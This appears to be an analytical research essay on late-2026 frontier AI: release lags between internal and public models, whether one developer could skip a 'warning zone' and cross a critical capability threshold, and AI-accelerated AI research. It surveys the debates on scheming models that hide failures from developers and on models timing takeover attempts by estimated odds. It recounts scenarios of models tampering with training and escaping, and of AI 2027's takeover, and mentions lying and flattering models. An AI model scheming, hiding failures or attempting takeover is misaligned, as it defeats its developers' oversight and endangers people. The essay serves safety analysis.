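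The internal model changes the forecast for when OpenAI will reach the loss range of 0.68 to 0.70 that Pachocki singled out. GPT-6.2 Astra was 0.061 above the top of that range, and the internal model was only 0.032 above it. If internal models improve at the same rate as released ones, OpenAI could have a model in the range about two and a half months after November, roughly two months before the trend in public releases would reach it.

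### Whether lags will shorten or lengthen

In the same essay, Shlegeris estimated the value of inside information in months. He imagined choosing between a job at a leading AI company, with all the private information that comes with it, and a crystal ball showing what he would otherwise learn *n* months in the future. He guessed that the two would be equally useful for AI safety at *n* = 2.5. Company employees he asked informally had a similar median view.

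This is close to the figures from the loss and AECI charts, but it covers everything useful that an insider learns, and Shlegeris considers the details of alignment training more important than early knowledge of capabilities. He is also well connected and hears many rumors, so an ordinary outsider would presumably need a crystal ball that sees further. He wrote before Anthropic released Fable 5, when its internal models were much weaker than they are now.

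Shlegeris argues that competition shortens the delay before release. OpenAI could hold GPT-4 back for seven months because no other company had anything like it, and he doubts it could now wait that long to release a leading model. The releases of November 2026 fit this argument, since OpenAI replaced its best model eight days after Fable 5.2 came out.

The pressure could reverse if one company got far enough ahead. A company confident of its lead loses little by waiting, and if its models speed up its own research, selling them would also help its rivals. AI Frontiers made this point about rivals in 2025 and warned that some important systems might never reach the public. Shlegeris adds that if research sped up this way, a delay of the same length would leave a larger gap, because progress would be faster. In the formula, *r* and *L* would rise together, and if both doubled, the gap would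 quadruple.

Safety concerns may lengthen the lag before release sooner than a secure lead does. In late November, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the released ones and very hard to control in internal tests. They said staff were considering whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might also hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

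The sources were anonymous and gave no measurements, but Anthropic's charts provided one ten days later. On a general index, the gap between Fable 5.2 and the November model was 6.9 points, which is large but not unprecedented. Anthropic gained 7.6 points in a single release with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. "Far more powerful" could still be accurate for particular skills. Mills points out that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Unreleased models have also caused security incidents outside the companies that built them.

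If the companies kept their best models internal, outsiders might still see some of what those models produce. Mills describes one option, offering access through products for fields such as science and mathematics. Shlegeris had already worried about such products, because it is harder to learn how a model behaves without using it directly. A published proof shows that some model could find it, but not how much better that model is than the last one on other tasks.

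If a government required certain tests before a model's release but not before its internal use, the lag would lengthen, because employees could keep using the model during the tests. Existing laws focus on disclosure. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them. Shlegeris writes that the SB 53 reports go to a state office every three months. That is about as long as the recent lags, so a model could enter internal use just after one report and reach the public before the next.

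Delaying a release widens the gap between a company's internal and public models, while delaying training narrows it. If Anthropic held back a finished model for six weeks while its research continued at 23 AECI points a year, its internal lead over the public would grow by about 2.7 points. The six-week delay Anthropic announced in November instead applies to pretraining its next model. It should slow internal progress by up to the same amount and give the company's public models time to catch up.

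## Whether a step can carry a developer past a critical threshold

In early December 2026, Anthropic's staff were using a model that scored 6.9 AECI points higher than any Claude model on sale. Nobody has shown that a dangerous level of capability lies in that range, but a developer with a gap like this could reach such a level before outsiders knew it was close. A local crossing occurs when one developer passes a critical threshold in a single step, regardless of the industry trend. The argument that a local crossing could happen and go badly has four premises.

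1. There is a critical threshold, beyond which nobody could correct a serious failure.
2. Making a model beyond the threshold safe takes lessons that only models in the warning zone, just below the threshold, can provide.
3. A developer's step can be large enough to jump over the warning zone.
4. The developer doesn't get those lessons from competitors' models in time.

If all four are true, a developer could start using a model whose failures nobody can correct, without ever having studied one close to it, while the industry curve climbs at its usual rate. The model wouldn't necessarily fail, since it might be safe through good design or luck.

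### Whether there is a critical threshold

The best-known case for a threshold comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide the development of AI into a Before, when it is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, and an After, when it could. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, argues that developers must align AI (make it pursue the goals they intend) in the Before, and that the alignment must then hold in the After, under conditions where nobody could have tested it.

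Yudkowsky's older name for this is the "first critical try". In an essay on MIRI's website, he grants that people could overcome all the difficulties he lists if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

Yudkowsky and Soares would be just as worried if the whole industry crossed the threshold together as if one developer crossed it first. They apply this argument to a single superintelligence or a group of them. Some suggest that several superintelligences could police one another, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would still get only one attempt at making the arrangement work.

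Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) makes the idea more precise. Carlsmith, who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, looks for the first point at which AI could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. He distinguishes four versions of that ability.

| Who could take over | Must they coordinate? | Carlsmith's view on preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| One AI agent | No | Possible, and worth working toward |
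| A group of agents | Yes | Harder, because people will probably rely on some of the agents to restrain others |
| A group of agents, all seeking power within a short period | No | Harder still, because cutting off communication between them isn't enough |
| A group of agents, all seeking power over a long period | No | Easier than for a short period, because people have time to notice and respond |

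The first version is closest to a local crossing. Carlsmith treats copies of a model as one agent if they are working toward the same outcome in the world, so a company's new model could count as a single agent even with thousands of copies running. He treats models from different companies as separate agents even if their goals are similar. One agent could become able to take over by gaining power very quickly or by starting far enough ahead, and a very large step by one developer could give its model that head start.

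Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) argues, against Yudkowsky, that the danger from a model also depends on the rest of the world. Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects that by the time an AI could decisively overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems will have either killed people in more mundane ways or radically advanced human research.

In the earlier example with four developers, each new model arrives two points above the best rival model if the developers are level. If one developer is eight points ahead, its new models arrive ten points above the best rival model. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it is five points ahead of every other developer's models. Every new model from the developer with the eight-point lead would then be dangerous, but no model would ever be dangerous if the developers stayed level, however high the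 scores went.

Carlsmith doesn't find this entirely reassuring. If people need AI agents B, C and D to restrain agent A, those four agents together may be able to take over. He thinks this is likely eventually if AI development continues unabated. It isn't inevitable, because the agents might have no unmonitored way to coordinate, and people could use tools that aren't agents for some of the defense.

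Competitors' models also do little to protect against a failure inside one company. If a new model tampers with its developer's safety research, the outcome depends on whether that developer's staff and monitoring systems detect it. An equally strong model at another company can't detect the tampering. The objection therefore weakens the case that one model could take over the world more than the case that one company could lose control of its own model.

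The threshold may not be sharp either. Carlsmith notes that any takeover attempt would have some probability of success, so there may be a series of increasingly capable systems instead of one critical moment. Boaz Barak's *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) adds that AI will pass human level at different times in different skills. Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares treat a continuous process as if it had only two states.

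Large steps are still riskier than small ones if the danger increases gradually rather than at a single point. Suppose the chance that nobody could correct a serious failure rises evenly from 0% to 100% over 24 points. If a developer improves eight points at a time, its first model in that range will be four points in on average, where the chance is 17%. If it improves two points at a time, its first model in the range will be one point in on average, where the chance is 4%.

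### What developers can learn before the threshold

The local-crossing argument requires that developers can learn things from models in the warning zone that they can't learn from weaker ones. People on both sides of the wider debate reject part of this claim.

Christiano agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but says Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot from ordinary trial and error. Carlsmith points out that people sometimes succeed at complex projects, such as the moon landing, on the first try, by practicing in safer but similar enough settings. If weak models are similar enough to dangerous ones, a developer loses little by skipping the warning zone.

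Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a long stay in the warning zone wouldn't be enough. They compare testing an AI to making a co-worker, Bob, the pretend dictator of a town to see whether he would rule the country well. The townspeople can still beat Bob up, so his good behavior reveals little about what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to fool an AI into thinking it has real power, but an AI weak enough to be fooled is not the same AI that will later have that power.

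Barak replied that there will be many Bobs, each with more responsibility than the last: one might do an intern's work, the next a manager's, and a later one might run a town. He finds it very unlikely that all of them would hide bad intentions perfectly when they do nothing else perfectly, so he expects to see progressively larger failures. If things go badly, he thinks it will be because people had many chances and missed them all. Yudkowsky answered that even if progress from Before to After is gradual, alignment still has to carry over from one to the other.

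Yudkowsky's view therefore gives little support to worries specifically about large steps. If no test below the threshold can teach developers what they need, a company that moves slowly through the warning zone is in nearly as much danger as one that skips it. Large steps matter most on a view between his and Barak's, in which failures just below the threshold teach developers something essential and failures far below it don't.

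Several critics also think Yudkowsky and Soares need a sudden jump to justify their confidence. One commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* finds their case plausible without a radical discontinuity but sees no argument that makes it certain. According to Lawfare's review, their book leaves three questions unsettled, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

Ryan Greenblatt replied to Barak that a model in the warning zone may also hide the failures that developers need to see. Suppose that models above some capability level can scheme (pretend to be aligned in order to gain power later) without anyone noticing, and that a takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers can then study scheming only in models too weak to hide it, but their remedies must work on far stronger ones. Models that can almost hide scheming reliably are also hard to study, because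 a remedy that seems to work may only have taught them to hide it better.

In such a case, the useful part of the warning zone is much narrower than the whole. If the zone is 24 points wide and models can hide their failures after the first eight, the developer will learn little from models in the remaining 16. Taking smaller steps there would produce more models but wouldn't help much, because researchers still wouldn't see the failures.

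Gradual growth in ability can also lead to an abrupt change in behavior. Another participant in the discussion imagined a model whose chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day. The model estimates this chance correctly and attempts a takeover when it reaches 23%, so the developer sees nothing unusual for 22 days. If the developer could make the model overestimate its chances by five points, the attempt would come on day 18, when the real chance was 18%. But if the model would act only at 99%, the same trick would lead to an attempt with a 94% chance of success. The participant doubted that anyone could measure these quantities well enough to use the method safely.

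Some models might act too early without being tricked into it. If a model expected a stronger successor to replace it soon, it might attempt a takeover with a 10% chance of success because waiting would leave it with no chance. Barak says he and his colleagues have already observed some propensity to scheme in existing models. Developers can learn from such early failures, but they may not. A critic in the same discussion complained that developers already see failures growing and only patch them one at a time. Christiano has a similar worry, since companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment and so won't have to solve it until it is too late.

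### The chance of skipping the warning zone

Suppose that the warning zone is *W* points wide and the developer improves by *s* points with each generation. On average, *W*/*s* of its models land in the zone. If the step is larger than the zone, the developer may land no model there at all:

chance of skipping the zone = 1 − *W*/*s*

This assumes the zone is equally likely to be anywhere relative to the developer's models. The table uses step sizes of eight points, as in the earlier example, and 3.2 points, the average public step at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google since late 2024.

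| Width of zone | Developer's step | Models in the zone | Chance of skipping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8 | 3 | 0% |
| 12 | 8 | 1 or 2 | 0% |
| 6 | 8 | 0 or 1 | 25% |
| 6 | 3.2 | 1 or 2 | 0% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0 or 1 | 38% |

Real steps vary in size, which raises the risk because a large step is more likely to contain the whole zone. Meta's best public score rose 26 points in four steps, an average of 6.5, and the formula gives an 8% chance of skipping a six-point zone. But one of those steps was 19.5 points, and a six-point zone placed at random in the 26-point climb would have had about a 50% chance of falling entirely inside it.

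The same calculation, counting only each company's largest step, gives about 8% for Google, 5% for Anthropic and 0% for OpenAI. These figures are low, but they apply only to a zone six points wide. Nobody knows how wide the real zone is, or whether a general index is the right scale for measuring it.

If skills such as hacking and biology have separate thresholds, a developer has more chances to skip a warning zone. If the chance of skipping each of four zones is 25% and the outcomes are independent, the chance of skipping at least one is 68%. A skill can also jump further than the general score, as Mythos Preview's ability to exploit Firefox bugs did.

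Christiano, who argues for gradual progress, guessed in an online exchange about algorithms that big jumps account for roughly 10% of progress (on a logarithmic scale) on problems people care about, and relatively smooth improvements for the other 90%. He added that his knowledge wasn't that deep. If AI followed the same pattern, a threshold at a random point on the scale would have about a 10% chance of falling inside a big jump. The chance that the jump also covered the entire warning zone would be lower.

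Christiano's estimate is about progress across a field, where jumps should be smaller than at a single company. Even so, o1 alone accounted for almost a quarter of the public frontier's rise between September 2024 and August 2026. This suggests that 10% isn't a safe upper limit for AI. It doesn't refute his estimate, because he didn't define a big jump precisely and o1 is only one case.

*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* summarizes Christiano's view that progress is gradual, smooth and relatively predictable. On this view, each advance adds a little capability, and several organizations adopt it before the next one builds on it. One developer's new model can be much better than its last without contradicting this view, as long as competitors have similar models. Christiano comes closer to rejecting large steps at a single developer when he argues that training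 won't have to cope with a drastic shift from low to high intelligence, because developers will keep training as intelligence rises. This describes a training run fairly, but it fits the experience of the company's staff less well, because they replace one finished model with another in a day.

Christiano also doesn't expect gradual progress to be slow. In 2022 he thought AI would probably take years, and possibly only months, to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognizable. A participant in the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports that Christiano now gives only a 40% chance to what he calls a slow takeoff, in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Even if progress sped up smoothly, the steps between models would grow unless developers also shortened the time between them.

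The same 2026 essay argues that methods developed for GPT-3 don't need to work on GPT-5.4. Developers only have to handle the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, then from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and so on. A critic replied that danger could stay near zero for many generations and then shoot up during an ordinary step. In his invented example, GPT-6 is probably fine, but GPT-6.2 behaves well in tests until its developer deploys it internally, then tampers with future training runs and escapes. (The example has nothing to do with the real GPT-6.2 Astra.)

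The critic assumes a warning zone so narrow that almost any step would skip it. He could fully accept the essay's claims about the size of steps and still disagree about the danger. Measurements such as the ECI help estimate the size of steps but provide very little evidence about the width of the zone.

A developer can also introduce a new model in stages, with few permissions at first. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* gives top priority to safeguards that let a developer change course if it finds it has built or deployed a misaligned model. Anthropic took a small step of this kind when it reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before staff could use it widely. Restricting a model's access should raise the threshold, because a model with fewer tools needs more skill to do lasting damage.

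But the model is no weaker during the trial. If it behaves well because people are watching and it has little power, the trial has the same weakness as Bob's term as pretend dictator. The restrictions may also depend on outdated tests. Carlsmith expects many early safety arguments to rest on claims that a model couldn't do a particular kind of harm even if it tried. He describes relying on such a claim as itself a critical try. A claim that was true of the last model could be false for one eight points better, so the developer must test the claim again before relying on it.

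### Lessons from competitors' models

With four evenly matched developers, the industry improves two points at a time, so three models score within a six-point warning zone even if one developer jumps over it. The table uses the scores from the earlier example, with a warning zone from 7.5 to 13.5. Its dates show when each developer's staff start using a model.

| Developer | Last model before the threshold | First model past the threshold |
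|---|---|---|
| D | 6, below the zone | 14, in month 14 |
| A | 8, in the zone | 16, in month 16 |
| B | 10, in the zone | 18, in month 18 |
| C | 12, in the zone | 20, in month 20 |

D crosses the threshold first and is the only developer that has never had a model in the zone. Moving the zone changes which developer crosses first, but it will always be one that skipped the zone. When equally matched developers take turns, the next record always comes from the developer whose current model is oldest and weakest. The 25% chance of skipping the zone therefore means that one developer in four skips it, and that developer reaches the threshold first.

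This holds for any zone up to six points wide in this example. In a 24-point zone, each developer would have three models of its own before crossing.

Real competition is less orderly, so this pattern is less likely. OpenAI made most of the steps on the public frontier, several of them by beating its own record. A company that crosses the threshold after a series of small steps like these may have its own models in the warning zone.

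Local crossings need not be rare even though one developer's lead is usually small, because a developer can take a large step and end up only slightly ahead. In the table, D's own model has improved by eight points when it crosses, but D is only two points ahead. A small lead makes it likely that some developer has had a model in the zone, but it may not be the one that needs the experience.

A long lead takes away even that protection. If one of the four developers is eight points ahead of the others, there is a 25% chance that no company at all has a model in the six-point zone before the leader crosses. Something similar could have happened on a smaller scale in November 2026. Fable 5.2 beat the previous ECI record by five points, so no released model had scored in the gap. A four-point warning zone there would have contained no public model. (Anthropic might still have had an internal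 one there.)

When competitors have models in the zone, the developer that jumps over it needs to be able to use what they learn. A participant in the discussion of Barak's essay replied to Yudkowsky's argument about Before and After that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a new setting alone doesn't show that a method will fail. His point also applies to lessons from competitors, which would carry over more easily if leading companies use similar training methods.

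Greenblatt is more cautious. Capable models are expensive, so researchers may have only a few distinct ones that scheme, and findings from those might not apply to others. A warning that a certain kind of failure can happen should be easier to use than a fix, which may depend on how one company trained its model.

Lessons from one model don't always carry over fully to the next within one company either. A second skeptic in the 2026 discussion points to OpenAI's o3, which had a reputation for lying, and says that Anthropic replaced a flattering Claude model with a better one that seemed colder and more argumentative. He considers these failures acceptable at the current stage, but they make him worry that developers can't handle each change as it comes. His evidence is anecdotal, and users' impressions of a model's manner are a weak guide to how it would behave near a critical threshold.

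Three chances to learn from competitors could still provide good protection. If each model in the zone had an independent 50% chance of providing a lesson that D could use, D would have about an 88% chance of getting at least one. At 20% per model, that would fall to about 49%. The chances probably aren't independent, because one obstacle can block all three. For example, if every company keeps its safety problems secret, the number of models in the zone makes little difference. Companies already have commercial reasons to keep relevant information private, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed.

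Developers also learn from competitors' models only after a delay. Suppose competitors release their models two months after internal use begins, and outsiders then need three months to find a serious failure and develop a fix. D could use the lesson from A's model in month 13, one month before D crosses the threshold. The lessons from B's and C's models would come too late, in months 15 and 17.

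### Crossing the zone before outsiders see it

Release lags can hide the whole warning zone from outsiders. If the zone is *W* points wide and a developer's models improve by *r* points a month, they take *W*/*r* months to pass through it. When the release lag is longer than that, the developer can have a model past the threshold before the public sees any model in the zone.

Crossing a six-point zone takes about five months at the industry's recent rate of 14 ECI points a year. It takes about three months on Anthropic's own scale, where the company's released models have recently gained 23 AECI points a year. Customers waited 15 weeks, or three and a half months, for a Claude model comparable to Mythos Preview. With a lag that long, Anthropic would have crossed the whole zone on its scale out of public view.

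Anthropic's unreleased models would illustrate this if a warning zone ran from 180 to 186 on the AECI, though nothing published suggests that these levels are critical. The internal model from September 2026 scored 181.8, inside the zone, and the November model scored 186.3, just past it. Fable 5.2, the best model that customers could use, scored 179.4 and hadn't reached the zone. Anthropic would have had one model in the zone to learn from. Everyone else would have learned of both internal models on the same day, too late to study the first before the company was using the second.

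Barak's optimism depends partly on avoiding this situation. He expects several companies to keep training and releasing models quickly, so that each model is only modestly better than the last, and he thinks it would be risky to have no competition and only internal deployment. The pace of releases in 2026 supports his expectation, but the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI over keeping future models internal are evidence against it.

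Even regular releases may leave little time to learn if progress is fast. In 2025 Barak was counting on noticeable gaps between an AI that can hack like a top expert, one that matches a top hacking team and one that matches a leading state. He based this on METR's time horizons quadrupling each year. METR later estimated that they double every 131 days, or grow nearly sevenfold a year, which would shorten those gaps.

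Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, also expects fairly continuous progress. But he thinks it will be too fast for a series of near misses in which an AI takes over its developer's data center, or persuades the company's leaders to trust it, and is caught before it can do lasting harm. If such failures did happen repeatedly, he would expect people to get several chances to learn how to control AI at that level. He asked Barak for examples of failures that would come before the first unrecoverable one and resemble it closely enough to help people prevent it.

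At 23 AECI points a year, a developer's models would cross a five-point warning zone in about eleven weeks, so they could do so between two of the developer's quarterly SB 53 reports.

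## How using an unreleased model can enlarge the next step

A developer can progress faster by using each new model to help build the next one, starting before the model's release. Staff use the model to write code, run experiments and analyze the results. This speeds up research, so the successor improves more or arrives sooner, and staff then use it in the same way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this recursive self-improvement, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

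A developer can use a model to help build the next one without releasing it. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for fifteen weeks before customers got a comparable model, and any help it gave them went into models that the public had not yet seen. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against safety tests that delay only the release, because the developer keeps using the model to build its successor in the meantime.

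If a new model's successor is already in pretraining, the new model can help mainly with the successor's post-training, so some of the benefit arrives one generation late.

### Faster coding and faster progress

Suppose a generation takes eight months, with four stages done one after another: three months for planning and coding, two for waiting on experiments, two for the main training run and one for human review. If AI makes the planning and coding ten times as fast, they take nine days instead of three months. The whole generation still takes 5.3 months, so the developer is only 1.5 times as fast. Even if planning and coding took no time, the developer would be only 1.6 times as fast.

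Real research is more flexible than this because researchers can use the time they save to try more ideas. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that an Anthropic researcher told METR people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. But the extra experiments also need chips, and some will fail.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of progress. Effective compute grows through training compute and through efficiency gains, and AI assistance speeds up only the second. If efficiency supplies a share *s* of normal progress and its growth speeds up by a factor *x*, then

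overall pace = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *x*

If *s* is between 60% and 80%, the range used earlier, doubling the pace requires *x* to be between 2.3 and 2.7. Cotra allows for two to three.

Finding efficiency gains takes labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so with fixed compute, *x* is the square root of the speedup in labor. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast to double overall progress. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required speedup grows over time. Cotra guesses that it will be about tenfold in late 2026, though she calls this very uncertain.

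Large productivity figures don't imply equally large gains in capability. Under the same formula, if researchers work four times as fast, *x* is 2 and overall progress is only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast.

The speedup in labor is also hard to measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that coding is only part of the job. He calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and the estimate would be too high if AI writes longer code to do the same work.

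Self-reports vary with the wording of the question. In a usage survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Anthropic had cited a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI was very unlikely to have been as useful as having every employee think, code and hold meetings at four times the normal speed. By October, Anthropic staff voting in informal Slack polls put their average speedup at 12 times. That is close to Cotra's estimate, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

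### How a doubled pace changes steps and gaps

A faster pace of improvement makes steps larger only if generations don't come more often. The table uses the earlier example of a developer that finishes a model every eight months, improves by one point a month and releases each model two months after its staff get it.

| Case | Months between models | Release lag in months | Step | Average gap | Largest gap |
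|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Pace doubles | 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Pace doubles and models come twice as often | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Pace doubles, models come twice as often and lag halves | 4 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

If the pace of progress doubles while the interval and the lag stay the same, both the step and the internal-public gap double. The chance of skipping a six-point warning zone rises from 25% to 63%, and the chance of skipping a 12-point zone rises from zero to 25%. If generations instead come twice as often, the step stays at eight points and the chances stay at 25% and zero, but the developer has half as long to study each model before the next one arrives.

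Bottlenecks affect whether a developer takes larger steps or releases more often. AI can quickly improve the plan for a pretraining run, but the run may still take months. If a developer can't shorten its runs, it will put the extra ideas into a larger step. A developer that gains mostly from post-training can release more often instead, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in early 2026.

Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, distinguishes a one-time jump in research speed from a compounding loop in which the pace reaches two, four and then eight times the original. Even mild compounding enlarges later steps. If every eight points of capability made research 25% faster, and generations stayed eight months apart, the first four steps would be 8, 10, 13 and 19 points. With a two-month lag, customers would be 19 points behind the staff just after the fourth model entered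 internal use, although nothing unusual had happened in any one generation.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The report relied partly on an internal survey about how staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer choices. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it could do all of it.

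Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speedup from AI, but less than a doubling. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below a factor of two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also described a speedup of more than two as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

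### METR's November 2026 assessment

METR then measured the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

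Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

| Analysis of benchmark scores | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5–2.8 |
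| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed spread of task difficulty. METR found that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. The figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

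The main estimate depends partly on unreleased models. Anthropic's released models gained 23 AECI points a year from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, only about one and a half times the old rate of 15. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models' results alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace. He argues that the recent internal models rule this out, and notes that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The internal models make a lasting change more likely, but there are few of them, and the benchmarks are close to saturation.

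METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If that share is applied to the benchmark estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

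Outsiders can't check METR's guess about AI's share, because Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of performance, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts from METR's report. They have to rely largely on METR's credibility. METR's published estimate of the pace is easier to examine, but its range is wide, from 1.1 (almost no change) to 2.9 (nearly a tripling).

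The difference matters for the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is a doubling plausibly due to AI. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the findings show that Anthropic already has. The central estimate of 1.9 has too wide a range to settle that disagreement.

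### How much research AI leads

In September, Anthropic published a more direct measure of AI's role. It says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic expects it to change if developers agree to slow down.

How much Claude speeds up research depends on more than its share of the work. If Claude's 26% took no time and people did the remaining 74% at their old speed, with tasks done one after another, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be larger because AI also helps with work that people lead, but it could be smaller if Claude leads mostly the easy parts or people spend much of their time checking its results.

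OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labor. In September, the company announced an automated research intern, a system able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise more slowly than the amount of code and the number of experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

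### Choosing better experiments

AI could ease the shortage of experiment compute by choosing experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The tested model designed each experiment and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran it, so the result didn't depend on the tested model's coding skill. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of H100 computing or 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline.

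Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it needed less than half as much experimental compute to reach the same score. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. In Cotra's simple model, multiplying the useful output of experiment compute by 2.3 would speed up efficiency gains by a factor of about 1.5, even if researchers worked no faster. But the 95% range for the 2.3 estimate is 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be slight.

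The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, while their final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both can be true if scores rise slowly with extra compute, because a small improvement in the score then corresponds to a large saving in compute. The result is better evidence that the compute needed to reach a given answer is falling rapidly than that the best answers are improving rapidly.

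TasteVal also gives every participant the research problem, and models look weaker when they have to judge what is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better proposal in 92 pairs on AI safety. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with papers researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the field but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Both tests treat human choices as the standard, so they would penalize a model with better ideas than the researchers had.

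### A takeoff inside one company

The scenario *AI 2027* describes an extreme version of this loop. As *Beware delaying public deployment* summarizes it, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research at the leading company in late 2027 and builds a successor, Agent-5, that doesn't share its developers' goals. By December, Agent-5 is far more capable than people, and the leaders of the company and the government defer to it. Only the company and a few senior officials see the acceleration as it happens. The public's models are months behind, which is part of why there is no effective response. In 2030, a descendant of Agent-5 kills off humanity, long after anyone could have intervened.

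This is a local crossing driven by internal use. Agent-4 can do the decisive damage without being released to customers, because its influence comes from building its successor. The industry's public progress curve could look ordinary until the release lag had passed.

*AI 2027* is a story with specific dates, so one event happening early or late is weak evidence about the rest. Even so, Mowshowitz thinks the doubling METR found is several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Pachocki has warned of acceleration from 2027, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic researchers described early signs that it might soon.

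### Bottlenecks and fast followers

Bottlenecks could stop the loop well before that point. In Cotra's model, each doubling of the rate of efficiency gains takes four times as much labor if experiment compute stays fixed, and more as ideas run out. Better models must therefore supply very large increases in labor to keep the pace rising. If they don't, the developer's progress speeds up once and then holds steady or slows.

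METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns holding back Anthropic's progress. That is evidence against an imminent slowdown, but Anthropic redacted the details of the analysis. A limit could also still appear at eight times the old pace, even if none is visible at twice that pace. So far, though, the forecasts have been too low. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

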